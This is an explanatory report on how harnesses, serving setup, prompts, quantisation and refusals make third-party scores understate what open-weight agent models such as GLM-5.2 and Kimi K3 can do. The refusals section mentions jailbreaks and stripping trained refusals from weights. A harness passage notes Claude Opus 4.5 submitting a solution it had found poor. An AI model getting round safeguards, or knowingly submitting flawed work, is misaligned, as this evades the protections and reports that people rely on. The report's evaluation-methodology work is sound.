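# Elicitation effort in third-party evaluations of open-weight agent models

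## What a third-party score measures and why it can be too low

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are recent examples, all from Chinese companies. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model only through an interface that the developer controls. Government institutes and independent testers publish scores for both kinds, usually the share of a set of tasks that a model completes. Readers use these scores to judge what an open model can do and how far it trails the closed ones. A score can be too low for either purpose, often for reasons that have little to do with the weights.

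Much of the published evidence comes from a few testers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces CAISI's draft guidance, which was shaped by its experience of evaluating frontier models with leading US AI organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is CAISI's government counterpart. METR is a US nonprofit that measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI agents can finish on their own. Irregular is a security company that tests models on offensive cyber tasks, and SaferAI is a French nonprofit that works on measuring and managing AI risk. Individual researchers also run controlled comparisons.

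### One task, three runs

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To have it repair software or work through a simulated network, a tester wraps it in a program called a harness (many sources say "scaffold"), which supplies the prompts and tools, manages memory and sets the rules for stopping. The model and harness together make an agent, which calls tools and reads the results in a loop until it stops or runs out of budget.

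Suppose a tester gives an open-weight model a small program that prints dates in the wrong order and asks it to fix the bug. The harness sends the model the instructions and a description of one tool, a command shell. The model replies with a command to list the files. The harness picks the command out of the reply, runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. After forty rounds, the model has traced the bug to one function, but it reaches its token budget, the limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it may read and write in one attempt. The harness stops, the grader tests the still-faulty program, and the tester records a fail.

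The tester doubles the budget and runs the task again. This time the model finds the right edit, but it puts a line of explanation inside the block that should contain only a command. The parser finds no valid command, so the harness treats the reply as a final answer and the run fails again. The tester then makes the parser more tolerant and runs the task a third time, with the same weights as in the first two runs, and the repaired program passes.

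Between runs, the tester was doing elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from ten governments' bodies, warns that too little elicitation hides abilities a model has. It also warns against overfitting, where an evaluator tunes the setup so closely to the test that the score is a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

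In its example guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them. "Spurious" failures, such as broken tools or a model's trouble with simple formatting, have an easy fix that works on nearly any task. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR calls failures "tradeoffs" when the fix for one task would do harm on others. The parser failure in the invented run is plainly spurious. The token failure is harder to classify, and someone has to read the transcript to decide, because METR counts a wrongly set token limit as a bug but treats an agent that runs out of budget by checking every step too carefully as a tradeoff. METR describes the scheme as informed guesswork that it had not confirmed by experiment.

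The same doubt applies to some current results. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one suite, although it often got through reconnaissance or an early stage. Irregular attributes this to weak execution over long chains of steps rather than weak technique. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes GLM-5.2 stalling partway through a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent must complete a chain of attack steps. But AISI says the record of steps alone does not show whether the model lacked cyber skill or the ability to keep a long task going. That ability depends partly on the harness, which controls how much of its earlier work the model still sees, so some of the shortfall may come from the setup.

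### Headroom depends on whose resources

Headroom is the difference between a published score and what someone could get from the same weights with a stated amount of further effort:

H(R) = C(R) − C(published)

C(published) is the score the tester reported. R is a bundle of extra money, skill, compute and time. C(R) is the best score someone could reach on the same tasks by starting from the released weights and using R.

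Suppose a model has a published score of 50% (all numbers here are invented). An engineer with a weekend and a few hundred dollars might fix the parser, double the token budget and reach 58%, so the headroom for that R is 8 points. A company with ten engineers, a compute cluster and six months might train the model further and reach 75%, which makes the headroom 25 points. Nothing about the weights determines which of these scores is the model's true capability. More resources never lower C(R), because their owner can leave the extra unused, and there is no natural point at which to stop adding them. An owner with enough compute is in effect training a new model, and a skilled enough expert could write the solutions into the prompt and score 100%, though that score would reflect the expert's ability rather than the model's.

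So a claim about what a model "can really do" must specify R and rule out including the answers in R. METR's guidelines specify R, though vaguely, by targeting what "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement" would bring within reach. It is not always possible to rank two bundles by size. A group with plenty of money and little skill may gain most from longer runs, while a skilled engineer with no money may gain most from a better harness, and which of them gets the higher score will depend on the task.

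Headroom also measures only how much a benchmark understates ability. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate it too. Test tasks leak into training data, and any task precise enough to grade automatically can also be trained for. A model can have ten points of headroom on a benchmark and still do worse than its score suggests at the work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

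### Three aims that need different setups

Whether headroom is a fault in a score depends on what the tester wanted the score for.

A tester who wants to compare models tries to hold conditions equal, but often has to choose between using the same settings for every model and using settings that work equally well for each. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says grading should always be the same for every model, but it is less strict about prompts and settings, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, the model scored 5–10% lower on three mathematics benchmarks without an answer-format prompt from its developer, so testing every model with one generic prompt would have lowered its score because of formatting. Giving each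 model its own best setup creates a different problem. Starace (2026) argues in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that when two teams each test a different model with their own best harness, the comparison mixes the quality of the harnesses with the quality of the models.

Estimating a model's ceiling calls for few tasks, large budgets, and people who can clear obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 write a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store, at a cost of about $1,000. Humans stepped in five times. Four interventions dealt with Apple's rules or a software crash, which an automated benchmark might well have counted against the agent. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of where it stored some credentials. One such success shows that the task is possible, but it is poor evidence of how often the agent would succeed again.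 Kapoor and colleagues say that such runs cannot cleanly rank models, since the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents.

The remaining aim is to estimate what a given kind of user could achieve, such as a hobbyist with one rented server or a well-funded criminal group. R then comes from outside the test. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). UK AISI also uses elicitation experiments to model threat actors. The ceiling can be the wrong number for this aim. A score 20 points below it may be about right for a hobbyist who will never build a better harness, but far too low for the criminal group.

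### Absolute and relative underestimates

A score is an absolute underestimate if it lies below what the model can reach, whatever happens to other models. It is a relative underestimate if it puts the model too far behind the models beside it, because the testers elicited those better. Suppose an open model scores 50 and a closed one 60, and someone then spends the same R on each:

| Invented case | Open model with R | Closed model with R | Published gap | Gap with R |
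|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal headroom | 65 | 75 | 10 | 10 |
| Closed model already well elicited | 65 | 62 | 10 | −3 |
| Closed model has more headroom | 55 | 80 | 10 | 25 |

The open model's 50 is too low in absolute terms in every row. It is too low relative to the closed model only in the middle row, where the ranking flips. In the last row, the published comparison overstated the open model's relative standing even though its own score was too low. The gap with R equals the published gap minus the difference in headroom, H_open(R) − H_closed(R). Evidence about the open model alone can therefore establish an absolute underestimate, but establishing a relative one also requires evidence about the closed model.

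An evaluator's caveat that its scores may be too low doesn't necessarily mean that it overstates the gap between models. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, tend to run lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, harness and token budget. This is good evidence that the scores are too low in absolute terms. But the caveat applies equally to Claude Opus 4.8 (87.1%) and GLM-5.2 (75.3%), so it is not by itself a reason to think the 12-point gap is too wide. UK AISI likewise says that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" the maximum capability of open models, because it did not pursue specific elicitation or optimisation. Whether that changes its estimate that open models lag by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks depends on how much headroom the closed models had left, which can't be determined from the caveat.

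### Why open weights sharpen the question

Closed models can also do better than their third-party scores show, but outsiders have fewer ways to improve their performance. They can mostly change only the prompts, the harness and the number of tokens, and can train the model further only if the developer offers that service. The developer can also monitor how people use the model, tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. Anyone who holds open weights can change the harness, the budget and the weights themselves, on private machines that nobody monitors.

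An open release is also permanent. AISI argues that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, improve safeguards or withdraw the model, so the risk of misuse is "persistent and irreversible" if the model has dangerous capabilities. The same permanence benefits honest users, who get a model that no provider can alter or retire. A tester measures the model around the time of release, with the harnesses and prices of that month. Copies stay in circulation while harnesses improve and computing gets cheaper, so the R that matters is the largest that anyone will bring to the model during its useful life. The developer of a closed model still has a chance to respond if a test misses something, but nobody has that chance after an open release.

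This argument weakens as a model ages, because someone has to find it worthwhile to spend R on it, and a person who wants more capability two years from now will probably download a newer model. The worry therefore matters most for the strongest open models in the months after release. Those are also the months that matter for AISI's use of the relative gap, because AISI treats the lag behind closed models as time for defenders to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. If testers have elicited open models less well than closed ones, defenders have less time than the published lag.

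### The early case for gains without retraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that people apply after a model's initial training: tools, prompting methods, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. For most techniques, a developer would have needed more than 5 times as much training compute to get the same improvement without the technique, and for some, more than 20 times. In one example, GPT-3.5 running inside a search-based agent beat plainly prompted GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, although GPT-4 had taken roughly 10 times the training compute. The agent used about 80 times the computation per problem. Where a technique needed fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

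These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took results from the papers that introduced each technique, whose authors had reason to pick flattering benchmarks and weak baselines. Many of the gains were confined to one kind of task, and Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining techniques would bring diminishing returns. They still concluded that evaluators should treat a measurement of dangerous capability as a lower bound, and that developers should leave a safety buffer beneath any threshold. They thought the buffer could be smaller where a developer monitors how customers use the model, but a developer cannot monitor copies of open weights on other people's machines. METR (2024) followed with preliminary experiments on agents built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate roughly how large such a buffer should be.

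Those models are now several generations old. Davidson and colleagues counted step-by-step reasoning and tool use as later enhancements, but developers now include both in ordinary training before release. The 2023 multiples are therefore a poor guide to the gains that remain for a model like GLM-5.2, and the later sections give current figures for each factor.

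## How the published evaluations were set up

To estimate how much more elicitation could raise a published score, readers need to know what the tester already tried. Testers differ widely in how much they disclose, and CAISI gives the most detail. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI names the harness, the budgets, the hardware and the numerical precision of the weights. Its May 2026 account of DeepSeek V4 Pro is nearly as full. Two older CAISI evaluations have short public summaries. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, covers DeepSeek V3.1, and CAISI's page on Kimi K2 Thinking followed in December. The methods for both are in CAISI's full DeepSeek report.

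UK AISI states its token limits and number of attempts for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. UK AISI and CAISI also state theirs for part of their joint work, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Irregular says almost nothing about its setup for GLM-5.2, or for Kimi K3 in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, except that it hosted the models itself. The Next Web's article on SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, is informative about refusals but not about the harness.

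The ReAct agent in CAISI's entries is a simple harness in which one model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. CAISI uses the version built into Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation software. It measures budgets in weighted tokens, which count output tokens in full and input tokens at a small fraction. FP8 is a compressed format that stores each model weight in 8 bits instead of 16. "Undisclosed" means the tester's published account omits the detail. A dash means the detail is missing from a summary or news story but may be in the tester's full report.

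| Evaluation | Harness | Budget | Attempts | Prompts | Serving | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek V3.1 (Sept 2025) | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking (Dec 2025) | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Inspect's ReAct agent | 1M weighted tokens; 500k on SWE-bench Verified | Undisclosed | Developer's recommended system prompt | Own cloud servers; precision undisclosed | Undisclosed |
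| CAISI on GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Inspect's ReAct agent; a version matched to the benchmark for ExploitBench | As for V4 Pro; 300 messages on ExploitBench | Undisclosed | Developer's system prompt, plus its answer format for maths | Own cloud servers; FP8 | Closed models' outer safeguards off; trained refusals on for all |
| UK AISI on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro (July 2026) | Undisclosed | 2.5M tokens on short tasks; 100M on ranges | 5 on short tasks; 10 on the range | Undisclosed | Not the developers' own services; otherwise undisclosed | V4 Pro refused occasionally; AISI retried |
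| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Undisclosed | 100M tokens on the range; undisclosed on ExploitBench | 10 on the range; undisclosed on ExploitBench | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Closed models' outer safeguards off; K3's did not stop it |
| Irregular on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (2026) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Self-hosted; otherwise undisclosed | Undisclosed |
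| SaferAI on GLM-5.2, in The Next Web | – | – | – | – | – | GLM-5.2 refused nothing |

CAISI has since assessed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and published the results on 17 September 2026, according to Anthropic's analysis of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

The gaps matter most for long tasks, such as the attack chains on which GLM-5.2 stalled. Neither UK AISI nor Irregular says which harness it used, so outsiders can't check whether the harness contributed to the stalling.

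### Generic and tuned choices

CAISI ran every model in the default built-in ReAct agent with the same weighted-token budget, so that the scores would be comparable. For each open model, it followed the developer's recommendations on context length, maximum reply length, the system prompt, the amount of thinking, and whether the model's reasoning stays in the conversation between turns. It also used the recommended temperature and top_p, which control how randomly the model chooses each token. Following these recommendations takes little more than reading the documentation, but ignoring them can lower a model's scores considerably, as some of the cases below show.

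CAISI used a more specialised harness for ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in developing software exploits. It rebuilt the benchmark inside Inspect, adjusted the ReAct agent to match the official public version closely, and switched on an option called AutoNudge. These changes make CAISI's results easier to compare with other people's, but they tailor the harness to the benchmark rather than to GLM-5.2. In its accounts of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, CAISI does not describe any harness work aimed at an open model's particular behaviour.

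CAISI used one task-specific prompt from a developer, an answer format from Z.ai. Without it, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on three mathematics benchmarks. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact final answer and a confidence score. Nothing in it helps with the mathematics, so the most likely explanation for the lower scores is that the grader missed some correct answers when the model presented them differently.

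The effect is large enough to reorder the two open models. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 beat V4 Pro on two of the three benchmarks (98.6 to 97.1 and 97.8 to 95.7) and lost on the other (95.5 to 96.4). If GLM-5.2's scores were 5 points lower, it would lose on all three. V4 Pro's maths scores in the July report match those that CAISI published in May, before GLM-5.2 existed, so CAISI probably did not rerun V4 Pro with Z.ai's answer format. CAISI doesn't say whether V4 Pro would also have gained from that format. The leads are small enough to be chance, but a prompt could also change the order on a benchmark where the ranking matters more.

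### How much the testers trust their own numbers

UK AISI warns that it "likely slightly underestimates" open models. The word "slightly" is AISI's judgement, and it reports no experiment to support it. AISI also doesn't say how much work it has put into closed models over its years of testing them.

METR disclosed more about its elicitation in an older report, *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), which states, "We performed only basic elicitation on DeepSeek-V3." METR reports that its simplest harness worked well for most leading models but not for DeepSeek-V3, which tended to repeat the same failing action, and that a more elaborate harness improved the results significantly. METR also says that it spent less time eliciting DeepSeek-V3 than it had spent on other models, several of which ran in harnesses that METR had found to suit them. Unlike AISI's caveat, this is direct evidence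 that the evaluation underestimated the model relative to others. It shows that the effort was unequal, but not how many points the extra effort would have added.

METR's report gives two different guesses about how much further elicitation would improve the model's performance. Near the top, METR speculates that much more elicitation, such as fine-tuning the model to act as an agent, would not significantly change the results. Further down, it speculates that basic post-training of this kind could significantly increase the model's abilities as an agent. Both guesses may be reasonable, but together they leave it unclear how much improvement is possible.

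DeepSeek-V3 is an old model that its developer trained mainly for conversation. The developers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 build their models to be agents, so the looping METR saw in DeepSeek-V3 is a poor guide to how much performance these two models lose in a simple harness.

### From a message to a tool call

A serving program loads the model's weights onto graphics processors and answers requests from the harness. The developer runs this program for a closed model, but for an open-weight model the tester or a hosting company runs it and has to reproduce several conventions that the model learned in training.

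One of these is the chat template, which converts the harness's list of messages into the single stream of tokens that a model reads. It also adds special markers to show where each turn begins and whose turn it is. Each model writes tool requests in its own notation, and a tool-call parser picks them out of the model's output. If the template or the parser is slightly wrong, the program usually keeps running, but the model looks less able than it is.

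Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes a test the company built after noticing that its Kimi K2 model performed inconsistently across hosting companies. The test replays a fixed set of multi-turn conversations in which the model has tools available. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which documents a later version, the test compares whether the model stops or calls a tool, and what the call contains, with a record from Moonshot's own service.

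vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran this test on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls from 4,000 requests, with none malformed. A Kimi K2 model that the engineer downloaded and ran on vLLM produced 218 valid calls.

The engineer traced the loss to three faults:

- **A missing marker.** Kimi's template needed a parameter telling it to add the marker that opens the model's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only those parameters that a template explicitly declares. Kimi's template did not declare this one, so vLLM dropped it without warning, and the model continued the user's text instead of replying to it.
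- **A garbled history.** In conversations that already contained tool calls, vLLM converted empty messages into lists. The template expected plain text and printed the programming notation for a list into the middle of the prompt.
- **A brittle parser.** Kimi labels a call in the form "functions.search:2". When the history contained labels in another style, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote "search:2". The parser failed on the missing prefix and discarded a valid call.

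After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls were still invalid because the model was calling tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to generating tokens that fit an available tool. The service also rewrites the labels in the conversation history before passing it to the model.

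The developer's service includes more than the published weights, so a tester who downloads the weights and serves them correctly may still get worse tool use than the developer's paying customers. Whether the resulting score is an underestimate depends on whose use it is meant to predict. Someone who hosts the model privately also starts without the aids that the service adds, although a competent engineer could build equivalents.

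The rise from 218 to about 1,000 valid calls does not show a fourfold gain in ability, because the count does not measure success on tasks. Losing four-fifths of all tool calls is easy to notice. Faults that affect only some conversations, like the garbled history, are more worrying because a tester can easily mistake them for a model's inability to keep track of long tasks.

METR avoided the parser problem by telling DeepSeek-V3 to write commands in marked blocks of code. It chose this method because a third party hosted its copy of the model and DeepSeek had not specified how its own service handled tool calls. The method is robust, but it differs from the notation DeepSeek's service uses, and METR thought the native method might have improved the commands.

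### Reasoning kept between turns

Recent models reason at length before each tool call. In the next turn, the harness can send that reasoning back with the rest of the conversation, or send only the calls and their results. If it leaves the reasoning out, the model has to work out its plan again from the calls and results.

MiniMax (2025), the Chinese developer of the open-weight model M2, published scores for both arrangements a week after the model's launch, because it had seen many users running M2 incorrectly:

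| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau^2 | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The biggest loss is on Tau^2, where the model serves a simulated customer over a long conversation. The smallest is on software repair, perhaps because the code and test results already contain most of what the model worked out. MiniMax reported these figures for its own model, without error margins, and used them to recommend its own service, which handles the reasoning correctly. Still, a 23-point difference is far larger than most noise would produce, and MiniMax had no obvious reason to exaggerate how badly M2 runs elsewhere.

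It is easy to drop a model's earlier reasoning by mistake. MiniMax blames OpenAI's Chat Completions, a widely used interface format that has no place for reasoning in later requests. Anthropic's format has one, but many applications leave it empty for models other than Claude. A harness written for closed models can therefore handicap an open one without a visible error. CAISI avoided this for both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by following the developers' settings on preserving reasoning. UK AISI and Irregular don't say how they handled it, and the M2 figures suggest that this is one of the more valuable details they could add.

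### Quantisation

Quantisation means storing a model's weights with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but may make it less accurate. CAISI served the FP8 version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its users. If so, the choice does not disadvantage GLM-5.2 relative to the product people buy. Someone with enough hardware could run the 16-bit version, which might perform somewhat better.

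The evidence on agents suggests that any such headroom is small or at least hard to predict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares coding agents at 16-bit and lower precision on 115 programming problems, with three attempts at each. Only one of the eight comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With 345 pairs of attempts in each comparison, a gap of a few points could easily go undetected.

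*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) compares matched versions of the same models on cyber tasks. The FP8 version of Qwen 3.8 27B did better than the 16-bit version on four harder tasks but worse on six easier ones, where it succeeded in 13 of 18 runs, compared with 17 for the 16-bit version. The suggested explanation is that quantisation impairs working habits, such as setting a time limit on a program that might run forever, before it impairs reasoning about the problem. With so few runs, this is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, a test of knowledge would miss the damage.

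Scoring rules can reverse a result. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, tested how well 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models recover when a tool fails temporarily. Under one prompt, the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B led by 28.3 points. When Hu rescored the same logs with a strict rule about output format, it trailed by 15 points, because it had recovered more often but also broken the format more often. Both models are much smaller than GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the measured result depends on the parser as well as the precision for models of any size.

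### Context length and hosting provider

Context length is the number of tokens that a model can process at once. To save memory, a serving program may support a shorter context than the model does, and the harness then has to discard or summarise earlier work sooner. There is also a limit on the length of a single reply, and a model that hits it loses the end of its reasoning and its answer. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* allows replies of up to 98,304 tokens for competition mathematics in its own tests of Kimi K2.6, but only 16,384 for reading text in images. A tester who applied the lower limit to every task would risk cutting off the longest solutions. CAISI used the developer's recommended values for both context length and reply length. No other tester in the table states its values.

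Someone who rents a model from a hosting company leaves most of these decisions to that company. *Token Arena* (2026) measured 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The best and worst were 4.8 points apart on a combined quality score and 9.5 points apart on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Some of this difference is surely luck, since AIME has only 30 questions and comparing as many as 19 services widens the gap between best and worst by chance alone.

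Controlled comparisons leave less room for chance. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran three models on five serving programs and six benchmarks. Scores differed significantly between programs even when the most probable next token was always selected, which rules out sampling as the cause. The size of the difference depended strongly on the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) likewise reports differences that often exceed several percentage points and are largest for reasoning models, but the ranking of the models stayed the same in 19 of 20 combinations of serving program and benchmark.

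That reassurance is weaker for a comparison between open and closed models. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, all the models move to the new serving program together. When a tester compares GLM-5.2 with Claude, GLM-5.2 runs on whatever the tester or a hosting company has set up, while Claude always runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner has configured for it. Serving faults can therefore lower the open model's score without affecting Claude's.

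*compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's public arena, where people compare chatbots in French. The arena at first ran open models with no system prompt, while closed models typically came with default instructions from their developers. The operators think this may have put the open models at a disadvantage, and they found one that needed a custom prompt to perform comparably. They also warn that some hosting companies may serve a compressed version of a model without saying so.

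CAISI downloads the weights and runs them itself, which removes the uncertainty about the host. UK AISI did not use the developers' own services for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, and it mentions this only because it affects the cost estimates. Readers can't tell whether AISI hosted the models or rented them. For Kimi K3, the two institutes say the hosting setup limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They published on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, so they probably couldn't yet download the weights from a public site as usual.

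### What a reproduced score can catch

CAISI reproduces a score that the developer has published to rule out serving faults. For V4 Pro, it used GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For GLM-5.2, it used both GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, and also took the matching scores as evidence that FP8 had not significantly degraded the model.

This is a sensible check, and it would catch several of the faults above. A corrupted download, a badly wrong temperature, or the missing marker that stopped Kimi K2 from replying properly would probably lower the GPQA score. AIME extends the check to long replies. Moonshot includes an earlier year's AIME in its own verification suite because memory bugs and quantisation damage show up in long outputs but not in short ones.

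GPQA and AIME questions each take one reply, with no tools and no history, so a check that uses them doesn't test the handling of tool calls or earlier turns, which matters most for agents. It would miss the garbled history that vLLM fed to Kimi K2, a faulty tool-call parser, or a harness that dropped the model's reasoning between turns. Moonshot evidently doesn't regard question-answering as enough, because its suite also has a separate test of tool calls and a full run of SWE-bench. The whole suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

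Precision is also limited. CAISI's GPQA-Diamond score for GLM-5.2 is 91.4 with a standard error of 2.0, so a match could hide a real loss of two or three points.

CAISI's agent scores also make a severe tool-calling fault unlikely. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, which an agent that was losing most of its tool calls could hardly do. But a mild, occasional fault in long conversations would be compatible with everything CAISI has published, and it would do the most damage on the long tasks where open models already look weakest.

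### Refusals

Most benchmarks count a refusal as a failure, so a model can lose points for declining work it can do. Safeguards can be system-level, meaning filters and classifiers that a company runs around a model, or model-level, meaning refusals trained into the weights.

For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. The joint Kimi K3 assessment did the same for the closed US models. The open models had no such safeguards to switch off, because privately hosted models run without them. In the GLM-5.2 report, every model kept its trained refusals, and CAISI did not test any "abliterated" models, which have had their refusal behaviour removed from the weights.

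This is close to even treatment for comparing ability, but not for comparing what people can access. The public can't use the closed models in the form that CAISI tested, while the owner of an open model can go further than CAISI did and remove the trained refusals too. The published gap is therefore wider than the gap between what an ordinary outsider can do with each kind of model, at least on tasks that the safeguards would block.

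Removing the open models' trained refusals would apparently add little to their scores in these evaluations. In a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused, through as many as 300 messages. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive tasks that the two institutes set. V4 Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's short tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past this by retrying the task a few times.

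GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI gave it, so a benchmark that worded its tasks that way could make the model look much less capable than it is. Public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, would not reliably fix this, because they tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

Refusals can lower a closed model's score far more than an open model's. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's evaluation, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. If a tester counted those refusals as failures, the closed model's score would reflect its safeguards more than its skill, and the open model would seem closer to the frontier than it is. CAISI prevents most of this by switching off the outer safeguards, but the closed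 models' trained refusals remain, and CAISI does not say how much they lower the scores.

### Two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 scores 21.4 on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9, in the CAISI report dated 8 July, which NIST (2026) released on 17 July. In the joint Kimi K3 assessment, published on 23 July and updated on 12 August, GLM-5.2 scores 24%. Both assessments describe the same 41 tasks, and neither explains the difference.

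The gap could be due to chance, which would produce one this large roughly one time in 25 if the later score was about as precise as the earlier one. A change in the setup is at least as plausible. For the first score, CAISI reports a limit of 300 messages, a matched version of the ReAct agent and the AutoNudge option. The institutes report no budget or harness for the second, so they may have rerun GLM-5.2 under the conditions they used for Kimi K3. They may also have changed how they add up the results. CAISI's first score is the percentage of available "capability flags" that the model captured across all the tasks, while the joint assessment describes its figure only as a score.

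The 2.6-point difference between GLM-5.2's two scores is small compared with the gap to Mythos Preview (57.2% in CAISI's July report), but not compared with the gap between the two open models. Kimi K3 scored 32%, 8 points above GLM-5.2's later score and more than 10 above its earlier one. The 8-point lead is the safer comparison because both scores come from the same assessment.

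## How much the agent harness changes the score

CAISI ran every model in the same simple ReAct agent, and UK AISI and Irregular did not say which harness they used. A richer harness might have raised the open models' scores. Researchers have published many harness comparisons in 2026, with results ranging from no gain to a difference of 39 points for one model. The task, the tools and a bad fit between model and harness explain much of that range.

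### From a bare loop to a full harness

Suppose an agent has to use a spreadsheet to find which shop sold the most in 2019. On the first turn of a ReAct loop, the model writes a line of reasoning saying that it needs to see the file, and a command that prints the first few rows. On the second turn, it writes a script to total the sales for each shop, but the script crashes. On the third turn, it uses the error message to correct the script, which then prints the totals. On the fourth, it calls a "submit" tool with the name of a shop, and the harness ends the loop and passes the answer to the grader.

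Nothing in this loop checks the answer, keeps a plan in view or shortens the history. If the model had written "I will now fix the script" and forgotten to include a command, some harnesses would have ended the run there. Richer harnesses add parts to deal with such failures:

| Addition | What the harness does | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Has the model write a plan or to-do list and shows it again later | The model loses sight of the goal or skips a requirement |
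| Review by a second role | Has a separate prompt, often to the same model, judge an action or answer | The model submits something wrong or badly formatted |
| Compaction | Summarises or trims the history | The history outgrows the context window |
| Prompts to continue | Tells a model that has stopped to go on | The model gives up early or waits for a user who isn't there |
| Sub-agents | Hand part of the job to a fresh copy of the model, which sends back a short report | Details of one subtask crowd out the main task |
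| Several attempts | Generates several actions or solutions and picks one | One unlucky choice ruins the run |

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes four harnesses. One is METR's plain ReAct agent. OpenAI's Codex is close to a ReAct loop with a better file editor. Anthropic's Claude Code can also start sub-agents, and both products have long prompts that tell the model to keep a to-do list. Before each action in METR's Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, several raters compare them, and the harness carries out only the winning action.

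Any of these additions can backfire. In one METR run, Claude Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan in Claude Code, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Compaction can fail less visibly. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses and inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash in one of them, Nanobot. In 38 of those runs, the harness had replaced a tool's output with a compaction notice before the model received it. One agent kept rereading small pieces of a file and did not start writing its solution until its 46th request.

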